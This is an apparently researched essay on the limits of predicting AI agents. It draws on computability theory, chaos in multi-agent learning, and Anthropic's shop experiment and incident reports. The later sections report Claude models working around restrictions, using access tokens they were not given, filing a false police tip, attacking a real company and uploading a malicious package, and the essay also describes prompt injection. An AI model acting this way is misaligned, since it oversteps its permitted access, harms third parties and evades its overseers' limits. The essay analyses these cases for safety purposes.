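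Boonen's fallback price in the Singapore case closely resembles the stub quotes behind the penny trades. Both are placeholder prices that nobody expects to trade at and that take effect when the genuine offers disappear. By the time Boonen chose 10 bitcoin as his price, in June 2016, the whole financial industry had seen from the events of 2010 that placeholders do get traded when a market empties. It had also seen how other traders regarded such sales, because the American exchanges cancelled trades that were more than 60% away from a reference price. This makes it harder to regard the accident at Quoine as a perfect storm, and it lends some support to Lord Mance. Kapoor had compared Boonen's price to a stub quote in his trial report, but Thorley struck that part out because it went beyond the questions he had allowed the experts to address.

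## What mathematics shows about predicting known programs and interacting learners

In both trading accidents, the people who might have predicted the outcome lacked information about what other firms and their programs were doing. But mathematicians know of several settings in which some kind of prediction fails even when everyone can read the code and knows the starting point, and nobody interferes from outside. How much this implies about AI agents depends on which kind of prediction fails and on what the proofs assume.

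### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose there were such a program, $D$, that always gave the correct answer in finite time. A programmer could then write a program, $G$, that reads another program's code and uses $D$ to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. If the answer is yes, $G$ loops forever, and if the answer is no, $G$ stops. When $G$ is run on its own code, it therefore loops forever if $D$ predicts that it will stop, and stops if $D$ predicts that it will loop. $D$ is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

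In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written. No method can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, shows that such a method would solve the halting problem. Given any program $M$ and any input, one can write a new program that runs $M$ on that input and then, if $M$ finishes, prints a password. A method that could always tell whether a program prints the password could therefore tell whether $M$ stops.

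Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply this to AI agents that can have a computer run any program. The simplest agent they study has the computer run a harmless program on the user's input and, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Anybody can understand this agent completely, but it is dangerous on exactly those inputs for which the harmless program finishes, and for some harmless programs no method can identify all of those inputs. They conclude that if the halting problem applies to an agent's tools, it also applies to the agent.

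The obstacle here differs from the one in the trading cases because everything about this agent's surroundings is known. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example with no tools or inputs. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when he wrote, holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A short program checks these even numbers one after another and performs a forbidden action only if it finds an exception, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps without incident, but that does not prove the next step is safe. Watching a program for long enough exposes any forbidden action it takes, but no method can certify as safe every program that never takes one.

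### Programs that somebody can still prove safe

These theorems concern arbitrary programs with unlimited time and memory. If a program may run for only an hour, someone can find out what it does in that hour by running a copy on the same input in a sealed test machine. Any time limit makes such questions answerable in principle, though answering them may take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, run for nearly the whole time limit. Franco and Gershenson prove that deciding whether an agent with limited memory and running time is safe is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes a very long time. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly.

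An engineer usually wants to prove one thing about one program, and she can write the program so that the proof is easy. For example, if the research group leader's mail program checks every address against a list, a short proof can establish that the leader's agent never writes to anyone not on the list. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof covers one mail program rather than all possible ones. In *Proving Program Termination*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko make a similar point about the halting problem. Turing's proof does not rule out a tool that must always be correct but may return "unknown", and such a tool can be very useful.

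Pérez-Acle also tested how often the difficulty arises, using 2.2 million randomly generated programs, and concluded that it is "adversarial rather than typical". The programs that defeat a checker are mostly ones that somebody built to defeat it, such as a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. This is reassuring for an agent that works only with its owner's files, but less so for one that runs code from strangers, because an attacker may deliberately supply such a program.

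A proof about one agent may not hold for a group. Franco and Gershenson point out that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might write programs to a shared folder but never run any, while another runs whatever it finds there. Each is harmless without the other. To guarantee a limit, someone has to prove it for the whole group or enforce it at a point that every agent's actions must pass through.

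Undecidability therefore gives little support to the strong claim about surroundings. It rules out a universal test for guaranteed limits, but a particular agent can still have a proven limit. It also gives no direct support to the weak claim, which is about inputs nobody knows in advance, because these theorems hold even when the inputs are known.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Undecidability matters only for unlimited runs, but chaos can prevent exact prediction within a few hundred steps. A chaotic system follows a fixed rule, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially on average. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos when two players learn to play rock-paper-scissors against each other.

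Each player has a mix of moves. Let $p_1, p_2, p_3$ be the probabilities with which the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors, and let $q_1, q_2, q_3$ be the second player's. The first player's payoffs form a table, $A$, with her own move in the row and her opponent's in the column:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \epsilon & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & \epsilon & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & \epsilon \end{pmatrix}$$

A win is worth 1, a loss $-1$ and a tie $\epsilon$. The second player's table, $B$, is the same except that a tie is worth $-\epsilon$, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. The players then adjust their mixes according to

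$$\dot p_i = p_i\,[(Aq)_i - p\cdot Aq], \qquad \dot q_j = q_j\,[(Bp)_j - q\cdot Bp],$$

where the dot means rate of change. The term $(Aq)_i$ is what move $i$ earns on average against the opponent's present mix, and $p \cdot Aq$ is what the player's whole mix earns. She therefore plays a move more often if it does better than her average, and less often if it does worse. Suppose that ties are worth nothing and that the second player chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns 0.25 per round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25, so the first player shifts towards paper. That makes scissors more attractive to the second player, and so on.

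In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, and neither can gain by changing her mix alone. The learners don't reach it. When ties are worth nothing, their mixes follow regular loops that almost repeat. Sato and colleagues report growth rates for five starting points, of which three led to chaos with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and four with $\epsilon = 0.5$. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that nobody can say in advance which kind an arbitrary one is.

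The growth rate is the Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$. While an error is small, it grows roughly as $\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, where $\delta_0$ is the initial error. The largest exponents that Sato and colleagues found were about 0.049 for $\epsilon = 0.25$ and 0.062 for $\epsilon = 0.5$, so 0.05 is a reasonable value for an example.

Suppose a forecaster knows the starting mixes to within one part in a million, and her forecast becomes useless once it is off by 0.1 (for instance, if she predicts rock 40% of the time and the true figure is 50%). Counting one unit of time as a round, this happens after

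$$t = \frac{1}{0.05}\,\ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}} = \frac{11.5}{0.05} \approx 230 \text{ rounds}.$$

If she measures the starting mixes a thousand times more precisely, she can forecast only $\ln(1000)/0.05$, or about 138, more rounds. To double her original 230 rounds, she would need measurements 100,000 times more precise. But if she took new readings every hundred rounds, each accurate to one part in a million, her error would never exceed about 0.00015. So chaos prevents long forecasts from a single observation, but she can still make short forecasts if she keeps measuring.

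Even a perfect forecast here would only give the probabilities of the moves, not the moves themselves. The equations assume that the players play many rounds between adjustments, so that luck averages out. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derive them from a step-by-step process in which each player keeps a running score for each move and chooses high-scoring moves more often. They also let the players forget:

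$$\frac{\dot p_i}{p_i} = \beta\,[(Aq)_i - p\cdot Aq] + \alpha \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{p_i}.$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly the scores affect the player's choices, and $\alpha$ is how fast old results fade. The new term is largest for moves that she rarely plays, so forgetting pulls her back towards an even mix. With forgetting, the players settled at the equilibrium in some nearly zero-sum games. But when Sato and Crutchfield set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and varied the value of a tie, they found repeating cycles in some of the games and chaos in a substantial share.

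### Complicated games and many players

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, tested whether rock-paper-scissors is a special case by generating random two-player games with 50 possible moves for each player. They varied how long the players remembered past results and how the two players' payoffs were related, from zero-sum to unrelated.

Learning usually settled down when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short. When payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, it usually led to cycles or chaos. Some of this chaos was much more complicated than anything in rock-paper-scissors. A player might almost never choose a move for a long time, with a probability as low as $10^{-72}$, and then suddenly choose it often. Galla and Farmer argue that in such cases an opponent could not collect enough data to extrapolate from past behaviour by any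 method.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied the same kind of learning but varied the number of players, their memory and the relation between their payoffs. They found that the range of conditions under which all players reliably converge on a single outcome shrinks towards nothing as the number of players increases. They could not simulate large games directly, because a game with ten players and ten moves each needs a hundred billion payoffs. Instead, they calculated the behaviour of games with very many moves and compared the results with simulations of small games.

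"Does not converge on a single outcome" covers two situations with very different consequences for prediction. The growing region is chaotic when players compete. When their interests are aligned, players generally settle into one of several outcomes, depending on where they started. Someone who has seen such a system settle can then predict it quite well.

Both papers are also about typical random games, whereas people choose the rules of the markets and workplaces they design. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, worked out which of the simplest games, with two players and two moves each, lead to instability. If both players want to make matching choices, or if one has a move that is better whatever the other does, even fast learners converge. Cycles and chaos appear when one player wants to match, the other wants to differ, and both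 learn quickly. A designer who can set the payoffs can often avoid that combination.

The results also make a cruder forecast possible. Galla and Farmer map which conditions lead to stable learning and which to chaos, so someone who knows roughly how a game's payoffs are related and how its players learn can estimate beforehand which to expect. Sanders and colleagues compare this to the Reynolds number, a ratio engineers use to judge whether a flow will be smooth or turbulent. An engineer can know that the water in a pipe will be turbulent, and build the pipe accordingly, without being able to predict a single eddy. This is close to a prediction by kind, and it is possible because researchers understood the learning rules.

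### Stable averages inside chaotic behaviour

A chaotic system can have averages that are easy to predict. Sato and colleagues note that in the zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors, every path gives the players the same average payoff as the Nash equilibrium, though payoffs in particular rounds may be far from that average.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, prove a similar result for very large populations. Imagine drivers who choose between two roads every morning. The more drivers take a road, the slower it is, and the roads are equally slow when a fraction $b$ of drivers takes the first. Let $u_t$ be the fraction that takes the first road on day $t$. If all drivers learn in the same way, a standard learning rule gives

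$$\ln\frac{u_{t+1}}{1-u_{t+1}} = \ln\frac{u_t}{1-u_t} - a\,(u_t - b),$$

where $a$ measures how strongly they react to the previous day. Suppose that $b$ is 60% and that 70% of drivers take the first road on Monday. If $a = 1$, the figure falls to 68% on Tuesday and 66% on Wednesday, on its way to 60%. If $a = 20$, the drivers overreact, and the figure goes from 70% to 24%, then to nearly 100%, then to 13%.

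Yet the long-run average is 60% in both cases. To see why, add up the equation over $T$ days and rearrange:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (u_t - b) = \frac{1}{aT}\left(\ln\frac{u_0}{1-u_0} - \ln\frac{u_T}{1-u_T}\right).$$

As long as $u_T$ stays at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, the bracket is bounded, so the right-hand side approaches zero as $T$ grows. The average of $u_t$ therefore approaches $b$, however much traffic varies from day to day. Bielawski and colleagues prove this for populations in which drivers start with different habits and learn at different speeds. A road planner who knew only $b$ could predict the average traffic on each road over a year, but not the traffic on a particular day.

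The average journey is still slower under chaos than at the equilibrium, because the drivers keep crowding onto the same road. The average behaviour of a single driver may never settle, even though the average for the whole population is predictable. The planner also could not work out from that average alone how bad the worst days are, which may be what matters if one of the roads leads to a hospital.

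Slow learning can prevent the chaos, as the case of $a = 1$ suggests, but chaos can persist even when drivers adjust their learning speed in a sensible-looking way. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) studied drivers who learn faster when the two roads have performed about equally well and more cautiously when one is clearly better. Chaos still occurred, even though certain long-run averages converged for nearly all starting points. The drivers' learning speed never fell to zero. Convergence proofs for games like this one usually require learning speeds that are small enough or keep shrinking, and such learners would be slow to respond if the roads changed.

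### Players who cannot learn to predict each other

A forecaster who also takes part in the interaction has a further difficulty, because acting on her forecast may change what she is trying to forecast. Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games perfectly rational players never learn to predict each other.

Foster and Young's example is matching pennies, in which two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, player B buys player A a prize, and if they differ, A buys one for B. When the prize is always a dollar and both know it, each should choose heads half the time. Each player can then correctly predict the probability of the other's next move, but not the move itself. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the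 coins lie, and assume that neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

Suppose A expects B to choose tails and therefore definitely chooses tails. If B is good at prediction, she expects this and chooses heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if she is indifferent between the two moves, because otherwise she takes the better one. If B thinks A will choose heads with probability 0.127, she is indifferent only if the values she places on the four prizes satisfy one exact equation. After any number of rounds, there are only finitely many forecasts she could have reached, while her values could have been any of infinitely many numbers, so the probability that they satisfy one of those equations is zero.

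That version of the argument works for players who care only about the next round, and Foster and Young credit it to the economist James Jordan. Their own theorem extends it to players who plan ahead. They assume that the players are perfectly rational, that each player's exact payoffs are private, and that the players learn about each other only by watching what they do. The theorem covers zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives every move some chance of being played. If the private differences in payoffs are small, it is practically certain that at least one player never learns to predict her opponent. Her estimate of what her opponent will do next is substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

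Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if each starts out giving some probability to the other's actual strategy. Later work by John Nachbar, which Foster and Young discuss, suggests that in games like this one it is hard to find plausible beliefs that meet that condition. Foster and Young also stress that the players are the ones who have difficulty predicting each other. To an observer, the overall frequencies of heads and tails may look perfectly regular.

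Foster and Young's players fail to predict each other because their payoffs are private and they can only watch each other's moves. A researcher who could read an agent's aims from its internal workings would have the information these players lack. If anything, the theorem supports looking inside a model instead of relying on its past behaviour.

Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, studied a less hostile world with many more participants. One of their illustrations is a dean who has to divide people between two rooms when some pairs get along and others don't. In their game each person $i$ chooses a room, $S_i = +1$ or $S_i = -1$. A fixed, randomly drawn number $J_{ij}$ measures how much $i$ likes or dislikes being with $j$. Everyone keeps a score, $Q_i$, for the first room relative to the second:

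$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \alpha \sum_j J_{ij}\, S_j(t),$$

and the higher her score, the more likely she is to choose the first room.

Only people's choices change in this world, yet they do not learn the best arrangement. They either get stuck in a worse one or keep changing rooms indefinitely. When relations are mostly mutual, people end up with a fairly high average reward, though well below the best possible. But small changes in the $J_{ij}$ can reverse whether a given person does well or badly, so nobody can practically predict who will do well.

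Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that long memories help people settle, which seems to contradict Galla and Farmer, whose players became unstable when they remembered more. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two models calculate scores. Galla and Farmer's players add up past rewards, so a longer memory also produces bigger scores and more extreme choices. Garnier-Brun and colleagues average the rewards, which removes that effect. Two reasonable definitions of memory can lead to opposite advice for a designer, so it would be risky to apply either to a real system without checking which one fits.

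The paper also gives the best mathematical support for the strong claim. Garnier-Brun and colleagues warn that in some complex systems the statistics themselves, and not just individual paths, depend sensitively on small changes. Even a carefully measured failure rate in such a system might no longer apply after a single participant left. A stable average like the one in the traffic example therefore has to be proved or measured for each system, not assumed. Guaranteed limits still hold, however sensitive the rest of the system is. For example, nobody ends up in the second room if its door is locked.

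### Language-model agents and the learners in the theorems

The learners in these models raise or lower the probability of each move after every reward. A language-model agent with fixed weights does not do that, but changes in its input can have a similar effect. A purchasing agent whose notes record that a supplier accepted a low offer last week may offer less this week, and the supplier's agent may record that in turn. This kind of feedback could produce cycles or chaos, but researchers cannot use the equations for rock-paper-scissors to calculate whether it will. They have to find out by observing groups of language-model agents.

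The error calculation does not carry over directly either. If errors between two agents grew at 5% a round, a 40-step task would multiply them only about sevenfold. But text has no equivalent of an error of one part in a million, because the smallest possible change is a different character or word. One word such as "not" can reverse an agent's next action.

Foster and Young's theorem applies even less well to language models. A language model is not a perfect maximiser, and can choose between two actions with probabilities of 55% and 45% without being exactly indifferent between them, so the step their proof depends on fails. Two companies that use the same public model might even satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, since each could run a copy to see how the other's agent is likely to respond, though they would still have to guess each other's instructions and private data.

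The results on chaos strengthen the weak claim in one respect, because they make the failure of exact prediction harder to fix with more information about the surroundings. Even someone who knew every participant's rule could not predict a chaotic system exactly for long without continuing to measure its state.

They give the strong claim much less support. A company can design its own agents to react slowly to one another, give them a common goal, and route every payment through a program that enforces a spending cap, but it cannot choose how a stranger's agent learns. If that agent behaved chaotically, the cap would still hold, but an average the company had measured among its own agents might not.

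## How tools, users and changing surroundings alter what a single agent does

An agent's surroundings can change what it does even when it works alone and meets no other agent that learns from it. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, describes an example in *Project Vend*. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI for safety, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was told to make a profit, but it lost money. It could search the web, change prices, keep notes, e-mail Andon Labs for stock and labour, and exchange messages with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the chat program Slack.

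### Where the surroundings enter the loop

The user's request is part of the opening input $x_1$. One employee light-heartedly asked Claudius for a tungsten cube, and others then began to order metal objects too. Claudius offered prices without researching them, and its steepest loss came from buying many cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. Someone with a complete account of the model could have predicted that it would quote prices without checking costs and give discounts to customers who pressed for them, but not that the staff would want tungsten cubes.

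After an agent's first step, much of its new input is text that tools return. Saxton (2026), in *The limits of Claude's web access*, describes two days of small, informal tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Most of the time, the model had not read the requested page. The program first checks a site's name against a blocklist that Anthropic maintains, and it refused Reddit and the BBC before sending them any request. CNN's server sent Claude a refusal but answered an ordinary request with a normal page. Booking.com's page came back blank. Whether the model receives a full page, a refusal or a blank page depends on Anthropic's blocklist and on whoever runs the site. A complete account of the model would cover only how it responds to each, including whether it admits that it has read nothing.

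Tools sometimes return hostile text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, so that the agent will follow them as if they came from its owner. This can work because the owner's instructions and the attacker's text reach the model in the same input. Developers can mark where outside text begins and train models not to take orders from it, but the training makes obedience less likely without ruling it out.

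A complete account of the model would help a great deal against prompt injection. Researchers could use it to search for injections that would work, and developers could then train the model to resist them. They still wouldn't know who will try an attack or when, but an agent's owner doesn't need to know this if she sets a guaranteed limit, such as giving an agent that reads strangers' mail no way to send anything out.

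Saved notes also become input. The shop's full history would have been too long for the model to take in at once, so Claudius wrote notes and consulted them later. On 31 March 2025 it referred to a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When employees objected, it tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with the security staff that never took place, where it had supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

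A complete account of the model might have shown which inputs lead to false claims like this, but not beforehand that the notes would end up containing an imaginary meeting, because that depended on two days of messages. But the owner can open an agent's notes and correct them before the agent reads them again, which she can't do with a stranger's web page.

Websites and tools may also change after testing. Suppose a supplier redesigns its order form so that the quantity box is where the price box used to be. An agent that passed every test last month may now order the wrong amount, although it has the same weights and instructions. In the earlier notation, $g$ has changed but $f$ has not. Someone who understood $f$ could predict how the agent would handle the new form once she saw it, but only the supplier knew it was coming. Owners can freeze their own tools or repeat the tests after each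 update, but they have no such control over other people's sites.

Finally, an agent's actions change the surroundings in which it acts next. Claudius gave out numerous discount codes, and many other customers then used those discounts to get their own prices reduced. After one employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days. A complete account of the model would have shown how easily it gives in, but not how fast news of the discounts would spread around the office. Restarting the program clears the model's input, but the cubes are still sold and the customers still remember who got a discount.

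### How errors build up over a long task

The simplest calculation treats every step as a separate draw. If an agent gets each step wrong with probability $e$, and errors are independent, the probability that it completes $n$ steps without an error is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, and errors are independent, it would complete about 67% of 40-step tasks without an error, but only 13% of 200-step tasks.

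In real agents, an error at one step changes the chance of errors at later steps, because the outcome of each step becomes part of the next input. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, with an error rate of 1% until the first error and 20% at every step after it, because the agent is then working from false information. The chance of a run without errors is 67%, the same as if errors were independent and the rate stayed at 1%. But the runs that go wrong contain about five errors on average, compared with 1.2 if the errors were independent.

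Errors may also be concentrated in a few tasks. If one task in a hundred includes a misleading page that spoils all 40 steps, and the agent makes no other errors, the average error rate per step is again 1%, but 99% of the tasks are error-free. Some agents also notice and repair their mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. So the average error rate per step is not enough to predict how an agent will do on long tasks. The forecaster also has to know how the model behaves after a mistake and how common misleading pages are, and a complete account of the model would show only the first of these.

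### The shop's later phases

Anthropic's sequel, *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase of the experiment. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a web browser, a customer database and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It was also newly instructed to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. A second agent acted as its manager.

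Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80% after the manager arrived, but the manager also tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money in spite of the manager. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, which suggests that much of the trouble came from outside the model's weights. But the model, the tools and the instructions all changed during the same months, and the employees were growing tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. To find out, Anthropic would have had to test the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools.

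Customers kept finding weaknesses. One proposed a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. During a muddled vote on what to call the manager, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic concludes that it is very hard to forecast exactly how agents will fare in the real world. Nobody could have predicted the onion contract, but further bad bargains were to be expected, because the first phase had already shown that Claudius was too eager to please and that employees would exploit this.

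Andon Labs has since given agents more to do. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and supplier relations. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports a $100,000 budget, a three-year lease, and problems with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. These mistakes resemble those of Claudius, but Luna's scheduling errors can also leave an employee without a shift.

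### Unintended actions on real websites

In the office shop, the people who misled the agent were colleagues who knew about the experiment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases involving outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

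On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police website to report that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's job was to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. The police later found the tip marked as spam. Anthropic explained that the instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police in early October.

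Nobody could have predicted which page the program would select on 18 July, but it was much easier to foresee that it would eventually select one like this. Suppose that a false entry would matter on one page in 10,000, and that the agent visits 20,000 pages. The chance that it meets at least one such page is $1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000}$, or about 86%. This calculation assumes that the selections are independent, which is reasonable because the program picks pages at random. Anthropic could have ruled out the harm without knowing any of these numbers, by having ordinary software block every form submission.

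Most of the other cases began with an obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, could not reach a scientific tool on a university's server, so it found a flaw in a script there and used the flaw to run commands. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the map's server. Anthropic calls this pattern persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it should stop. Its engineers have since built software that blocked all the described cases in tests.

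### The same model with edited evidence

The shop and the October cases do not separate the effect of the model from that of its surroundings, because nobody varied one while keeping the other fixed. Anthropic made that comparison in an assessment published on 9 September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it.

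Anthropic's researchers cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, edited the evidence the model could see and let the same model continue. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, it acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The two models received different edits, so they can be compared only loosely. Each result still shows how much changing the input altered the same model's behaviour, which was a good deal for Opus 4.7 and very little for Mythos 5.

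A further test gives the clearest evidence that an agent's earlier steps change how it interprets later ones. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single tool results from the incident, without the steps that came before. These copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. The weights and the tool results were the same, so the difference must come from the text that had accumulated earlier in the run.

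Chance also played a part. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real. When the researchers reran it from points in the same record, it usually carried on attacking. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. This made it possible for Mythos 5 to act beyond the scope of the exercise, but it did so in only 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

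The September assessment also compared models in a simulated copy of the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

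### Whether the surroundings only reveal a weak model

That drop from 80% to 30% supports the objection that these episodes may come from poor models, and that the surroundings only gave them an opportunity to go wrong. On this view, a better model would have stopped or asked.

Anthropic moved towards this view of the break-ins. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures. By September, after the experiments with edited evidence, it attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, but still believed that the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. These beliefs are consistent, because if the harm required both a reckless model and an open connection, removing either would have prevented it. It would then make little sense to ask what percentage of the harm each one caused.

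Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) conclude in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* that an unpredictable environment is the main threat to an agent's reliability in use. But they assume an agent that scored perfectly before release and set aside tool failures and hostile inputs, which leaves few possible causes other than the environment. Even so, they attribute the problem to the gap between a changing environment and the agent's limited ability to adapt to it, and that limited ability is a property of the model.

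A fairer way to judge each case is to ask whether a better model, given exactly the same input, would have avoided the harm and still done its job. The test includes doing the job because an agent that asks permission for everything would avoid harm but be useless.

By this standard, the objection holds for the false tip, because the page showed that the form concerned a real murder and the model needed no further information to leave it alone. It also holds for the access tokens and the fees, since the model had run into the restriction before it worked around it. It mostly holds for the onions, because the law was public. It holds only partly for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but almost never questioned whether it had permission. A better model would have questioned this, but the instructions did not say which systems it could attack, and the same model behaved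 better when the clues were clearer.

A better model would have looked up the cost of the tungsten cubes, but showing costs to the old model might also have fixed the problem. When a web request failed, a better model would have admitted that it had not read the page, but no model could have reported what the page contained. Nobody knows what set off the blue blazer episode, so it is unclear whether a better model or different surroundings would have prevented it.

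The objection fails when the input contains no sign of trouble. Suppose a thief takes over a collaborator's e-mail account and asks the research group leader's agent for a draft that the collaborator often requests. If the message matches an honest one character for character, the model's input $x$ is the same in both cases, and so is $f(x)$. However good the model is, it is as likely to send the draft to the thief as to the collaborator. The agent could telephone the collaborator every time, but then it would have little advantage over the leader answering the mail herself. None of the incidents described here is clearly of this kind, which supports the objection as far as recent accidents are concerned.

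Testing every combination of several models and several settings would give better evidence. If the best models did almost no harm in any setting and still finished their tasks, the weakness was in the earlier models. If even the best models went wrong whenever a certain feature of the setting changed, the setting would deserve more of the attention. Showing the same inputs to experienced people would also help, because it is unreasonable to call a failure a defect of the model when they can't spot the danger either.

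Even if the objection is right in nearly every case, exact prediction would still fail, because an agent that ran a shop faultlessly would sell tungsten in one office and chocolate milk in another. That kind of unpredictability is harmless. A lasting weakness in the model, on the other hand, is easier to foresee than a rare combination of circumstances. Anyone who knows that a model works around restrictions can expect trouble wherever a restriction blocks its task, even on unfamiliar websites.

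## How groups of agents produce behaviour that no single agent shows

When several agents work in the same place, each becomes part of the others' surroundings, because one agent can use a file that another has saved. Group-level behaviour is an outcome that depends on agents exchanging information or reacting to one another and does not appear when each runs alone. The crowding in the two-road example is group-level behaviour, since a driver who has both roads to herself never encounters crowding.

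An outcome is group-level when it depends on agents interacting, not just on how many there are. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a leaked password. If 1,200 agents work separately, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a password, but on average only 1.2 of them will. If an agent that finds one can post it where the others will read it, all 1,200 have it within minutes.

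Nor is group-level behaviour always hard to predict. Suppose two agents run on the same model, $f$, and share a store of notes, $w$:

$$a_t = f(x_t), \qquad b_t = f(y_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = h(w_t, a_t, b_t).$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two agents' actions, $h$ is the rule that updates the store, and the inputs $x_t$ and $y_t$ include whatever each agent last read from it. If nobody else uses the store and the model always gives the same response to the same input, someone who knows $f$, $h$ and both tasks can run the pair in advance and see everything they will do. But she can't predict the pair's behaviour by testing each agent alone, because neither agent then receives the other's notes.

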